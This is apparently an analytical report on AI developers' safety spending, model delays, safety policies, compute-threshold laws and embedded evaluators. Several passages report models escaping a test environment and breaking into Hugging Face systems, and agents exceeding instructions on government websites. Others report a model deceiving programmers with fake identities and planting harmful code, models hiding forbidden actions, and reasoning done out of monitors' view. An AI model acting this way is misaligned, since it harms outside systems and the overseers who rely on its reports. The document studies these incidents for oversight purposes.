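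Nobody can yet compare companies' safety spending fairly, because developers have no common definition of safety work. One company might count training a model to follow instructions as safety, while another counts it as product improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that comparisons would need a shared method and independent checks. Google's and Meta's total spending is even less useful, since it covers advertising, cloud services and much else. There is no comparable measure of staffing either, because many people work on both safety and capability.

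Most independent assessments don't measure spending on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the leading companies in its *AI Safety Index* in the summer of 2025. None of them got better than a D for existential safety, which includes their plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. The grades were based on things like policies, testing and published research, but not budgets. METR's 2026 assessments of Anthropic covered risk and the pace of research.

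Even a reliable increase in safety spending wouldn't show that the build-out had caused it. Anthropic's revenue, its models' abilities and the number of serious incidents all rose during the same period, and any of these could lead a company to spend more on safety. Repeated measurements from several companies would help, especially if some expanded their computing faster than others. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Dean and Larsen think audits could keep the error in such figures to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of a company's total compute, audits could verify a large cut in capability research but not a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

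### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a safety team called Superalignment and promised it 20 percent of the computing the company had secured up to that point. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and never came close to giving it 20 percent. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and later worked on *AI 2027*, told Fortune that the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

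Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would also have become less significant over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 total is 20,000, which is 1.2 percent of the 2025 total. The promise may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the amount larger. But it covered only computing secured by July 2023, so it did not guarantee safety work any share of the data centers OpenAI arranged to use later.

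### From long-term research to tools for current models

People who expect very capable AI soon have a reason to prefer safety research that pays off quickly. Suppose one project takes a year and another takes five, but the longer one would be three times as useful if finished before that AI arrives. Someone who thinks the short project has an 80 percent chance of finishing in time and the long one 20 percent should prefer the short one, since 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.2 × 3. If the chances were 95 and 85 percent, the long project would have about 2.7 times the expected value of the short one.

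For years, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce a model's behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and how their training carries over to new situations.

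Many of the team's reasons come from problems with existing models. Researchers often check for bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the team has spent more time investigating why.

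Research results pushed the team in the same direction. Explaining a model completely turned out to be difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on these tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

Short forecasts make the team's decision more sensible, but may not have caused it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2025, after a year in which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had moved their forecasts later. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team wanted to test its work on real problems in current models instead of trying to understand a model completely. One of its examples is an Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet could tell that researchers were testing it, in which directly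 adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does describe the team's aim as solving problems "on the critical path to AGI going well." But disappointing results could have led to the same decision even if the team had expected AGI to take decades.

If AI progresses more slowly than expected, this shift could leave researchers with good tools for the models of 2026 and less understanding of how AI models work in general. The same could happen if progress is fast and the tools stop working on stronger models. A company with a large enough budget can fund both kinds of research, so higher total spending could help even if safety's share stays the same.

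Some safety work also needs more computing power than it used to. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for doing this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on October 6, almost three months early.

As companies run more AI agents in their new data centers, they will also have to use more computing to monitor them, just to keep the same level of oversight. In August, Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents before the agents could act, and blocked about one in 47,000. Other systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look and pass the 50 most urgent to people.

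## Have companies delayed or restricted models because of what they can do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models because of what they could do or how they behaved. In 2026, Anthropic kept one model from the public for about two months, and OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled another. The companies based these decisions on tests of existing models and on incidents in which models attacked real computer systems. Neither company has cited the size of its data centers as a reason.

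### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. The model could find unknown security flaws and write programs to exploit them with little human help. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. The model's overall score was also several months ahead of the company's trend, but Anthropic restricted access because of the model's hacking ability.

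In June, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public: Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5. It split the 5.2 models the same way in November. Anthropic now withholds only the version with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI kept releasing models, but by September it was also restricting its strongest hacking tools to chosen testers. In February it had released its first model with what it calls High capability in cybersecurity, and according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it strengthened its safeguards with each later release.

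### OpenAI slows down Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it had secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

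OpenAI soon also delayed its next model, Astra, which had no part in the incident. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and expanded its safety testing.

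On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating. In one test, Astra had built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model to a limited group on September 3, with other customers to follow "in the coming days," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first warning on August 7, but the delay may have been shorter, since Astra might not have been ready for release when the warning came.

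OpenAI used the time to improve the model and the systems around it. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests that were disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Monitoring Astra and similar models adds about 20 percent to the inference compute the monitored work uses.

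These results proved too reassuring because OpenAI's test had covered one kind of misbehavior well but missed another. On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive programmers and put harmful code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

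Anthropic did not slow down. On August 14 it said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its models had also got into outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused, which may have been another reason for its pause.

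### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training again on September 25, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for a Department of Education database, though they collected only public information. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

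Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to exceed instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorized task and one of reporting what it had done. OpenAI therefore cancelled the model because of how it behaved, not because it was too capable.

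GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI went without the planned upgrade for only about a month. The company had said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.2 is one of these, OpenAI did not have to repeat the pretraining. In that case it lost some later training and some sales, much less than the cost of a whole model.

The decision still had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before the company's annual event for developers and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He argues against dismissing it as publicity, since investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns. He also thinks a government should make such decisions, because the next company may choose differently. OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November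 9, and Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, by Artificial Analysis's count.

### Did any decision rest on a forecast?

The table lists what each company was reacting to. The two oldest entries were responses to what OpenAI expected of coming models, and neither delayed a release.

| Decision | What the company was reacting to | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds biology safeguards, June 2025 | Expected ability of coming models | No delay |
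| OpenAI plans for High cyber risk, December 2025 | Expected ability of coming models | No delay |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tests of the model | About two months, until Fable 5 |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, July 2026 | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned run, summer 2026 | The incident and tests of Astra | Until August 28 |
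| OpenAI slows Astra's release, August 2026 | Tests of the model | At most 27 days |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | Incidents on government websites | Until it had more safeguards |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests of the model | Replaced in November |

The training run that OpenAI held back over the summer is the closest example of a delay based on an expected jump in capability. It was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra. In the meantime, OpenAI trained at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. But it attributed the delay to the Hugging Face incident, Astra's test results and fast progress in its research. It restarted the run once the new security requirements were in place, still without knowing how capable the resulting models would be.

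Forecasts have had more influence on preparation. In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could pose a High risk in cybersecurity (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). It released its first model at that level two months later, so the forecast gave it some time to prepare. Data centers could likewise give a company a reason to build safeguards early. A developer already knows how large its next training run will be, so outside estimates like Epoch AI's are more useful to governments and competitors.

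Waiting for test results is reasonable when scale predicts ability so poorly. A company that delayed every unusually large run would sometimes delay an ordinary model, such as GPT-4.5 or Grok 4. But tests of a finished model come late. Anthropic's staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced the model, and the Hugging Face incident happened before any release decision.

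OpenAI has since moved some checks earlier. Models like Astra must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, according to the company's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to document the safety of any leading reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November, the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements slow releases.

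### How company policies treat scale

Leading developers publish safety policies that set out which abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do about them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies include timetables for testing and conditions for halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. Scale has mostly affected the testing timetables.

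Anthropic's earlier policy required a new assessment when a model's effective compute had risen fourfold since the last one. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the time between assessments is:

ln(4) / ln(15) ≈ 0.51 years, or about six months

OpenAI's original policy, from December 2023, called for testing at every doubling, or about every three months at the same pace. A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would use four to five times the compute guessed for the Mythos generation, enough to trigger an assessment under either rule even without better algorithms. The assessment would not have stopped anything unless it found a dangerous ability that the company could not yet protect against, in which case Anthropic had promised to pause.

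Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version of its policy requires a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models and how well its safeguards work, with outside review of some reports. TIME reported that month that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

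Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic had also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and one company probably could not achieve some of the old policy's strongest safeguards without government help.

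On November 18, the day before Anthropic went public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the dropped promise. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with people who want AI to advance faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Because the signers disagree so much about AI, the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for any particular policy.

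In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone reduced risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule could, which supports part of Anthropic's argument. But the reduction from a common rule was so large that even a quarter of it would be well worth having. A broken promise may also weaken the trust between rivals that a joint slowdown depends on.

OpenAI's current policy restricts models based on their capabilities, not their scale. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with High capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model with Critical capability, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The August warning about Astra therefore affected training as well as the launch. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a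 board committee oversees the leaders.

The policy lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's written commitment is still stronger than Anthropic's, but this exception makes it conditional. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the policy, most of which dates from 2023.

### A proposed limit on pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that would depend much more directly on scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and its logarithm is the loss in the scaling law for pretraining.

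Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until researchers reach a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the programs that check a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal and notes that it also allows other measurements.

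A limit of this kind would be based on a forecast, unlike the decisions in the table. It would also make the size of data centers relevant, because the scaling law predicts how far the loss falls as training compute grows. An outsider who knew the size of a company's data centers could then estimate when the company would reach the limit, although better training methods would bring the date forward.

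Davidmanheim points out a technical problem with the measure. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. As an invented example, suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total error of 700. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their errors per token are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second model appears to be far past the limit. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would fix this, but companies would also have to test their models on the same text and make sure none had trained on it.

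A more basic weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed almost all the progress from reasoning models. Mowshowitz still considers the measure highly useful and wants other companies to publish their figures.

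Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a limit on pretraining could slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the record score (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). By this estimate, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. If the same held for the leading companies, their ECI gains would fall from 14 points a year to about 7, but Ivanov isn't sure that it would. Under a limit, companies would put their new chips into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which might then improve faster.

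No other company has to accept the proposal. OpenAI has also asked for broader limits. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws already set training compute thresholds above which models need extra scrutiny. None of them requires a company to stop when it passes the threshold.

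| Law | Threshold | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
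| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses what the law calls systemic risk, but the developer can try to show that it doesn't. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it must base that decision on evidence about the model rather than on its size. In New York, the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than 11,000 times that. Illinois will go further by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

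Legislators chose these numbers when such large training runs were rare. Training GPT-4 took about twice the EU threshold, and training Grok-3 took more than four times the American one. At 40 percent utilization, all the chips at Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under five hours and 10²⁶ in less than two days. The thresholds still separate the leading developers from small ones, but runs above them are no longer unusually large. A developer has the same duties for a model trained with 50 times the American threshold as for one just above it, so larger data centers will hardly change what these laws require of the companies that own them.

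The laws have affected how companies write their policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to match California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). This framework applies to models that meet the legal compute thresholds. A separate document, the Preparedness Framework, governs whether OpenAI may release a model and doesn't use those thresholds.

### Evaluators inside the companies

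Outside evaluators used to get access to a model shortly before its release, if at all. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

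OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreed on a scope of work with each of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, scores for unreleased models showed that Anthropic was still progressing faster than its old trend, which was not clear from the released models alone. An evaluator with access to unreleased models could warn of a jump in capability months before the public saw the model.

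But METR's access was limited, and Anthropic redacted much of its best evidence. Evaluators can see only what a company has already trained or planned. Their reports may make releasing a dangerous model embarrassing, but at both companies the leaders still decide whether to release it.
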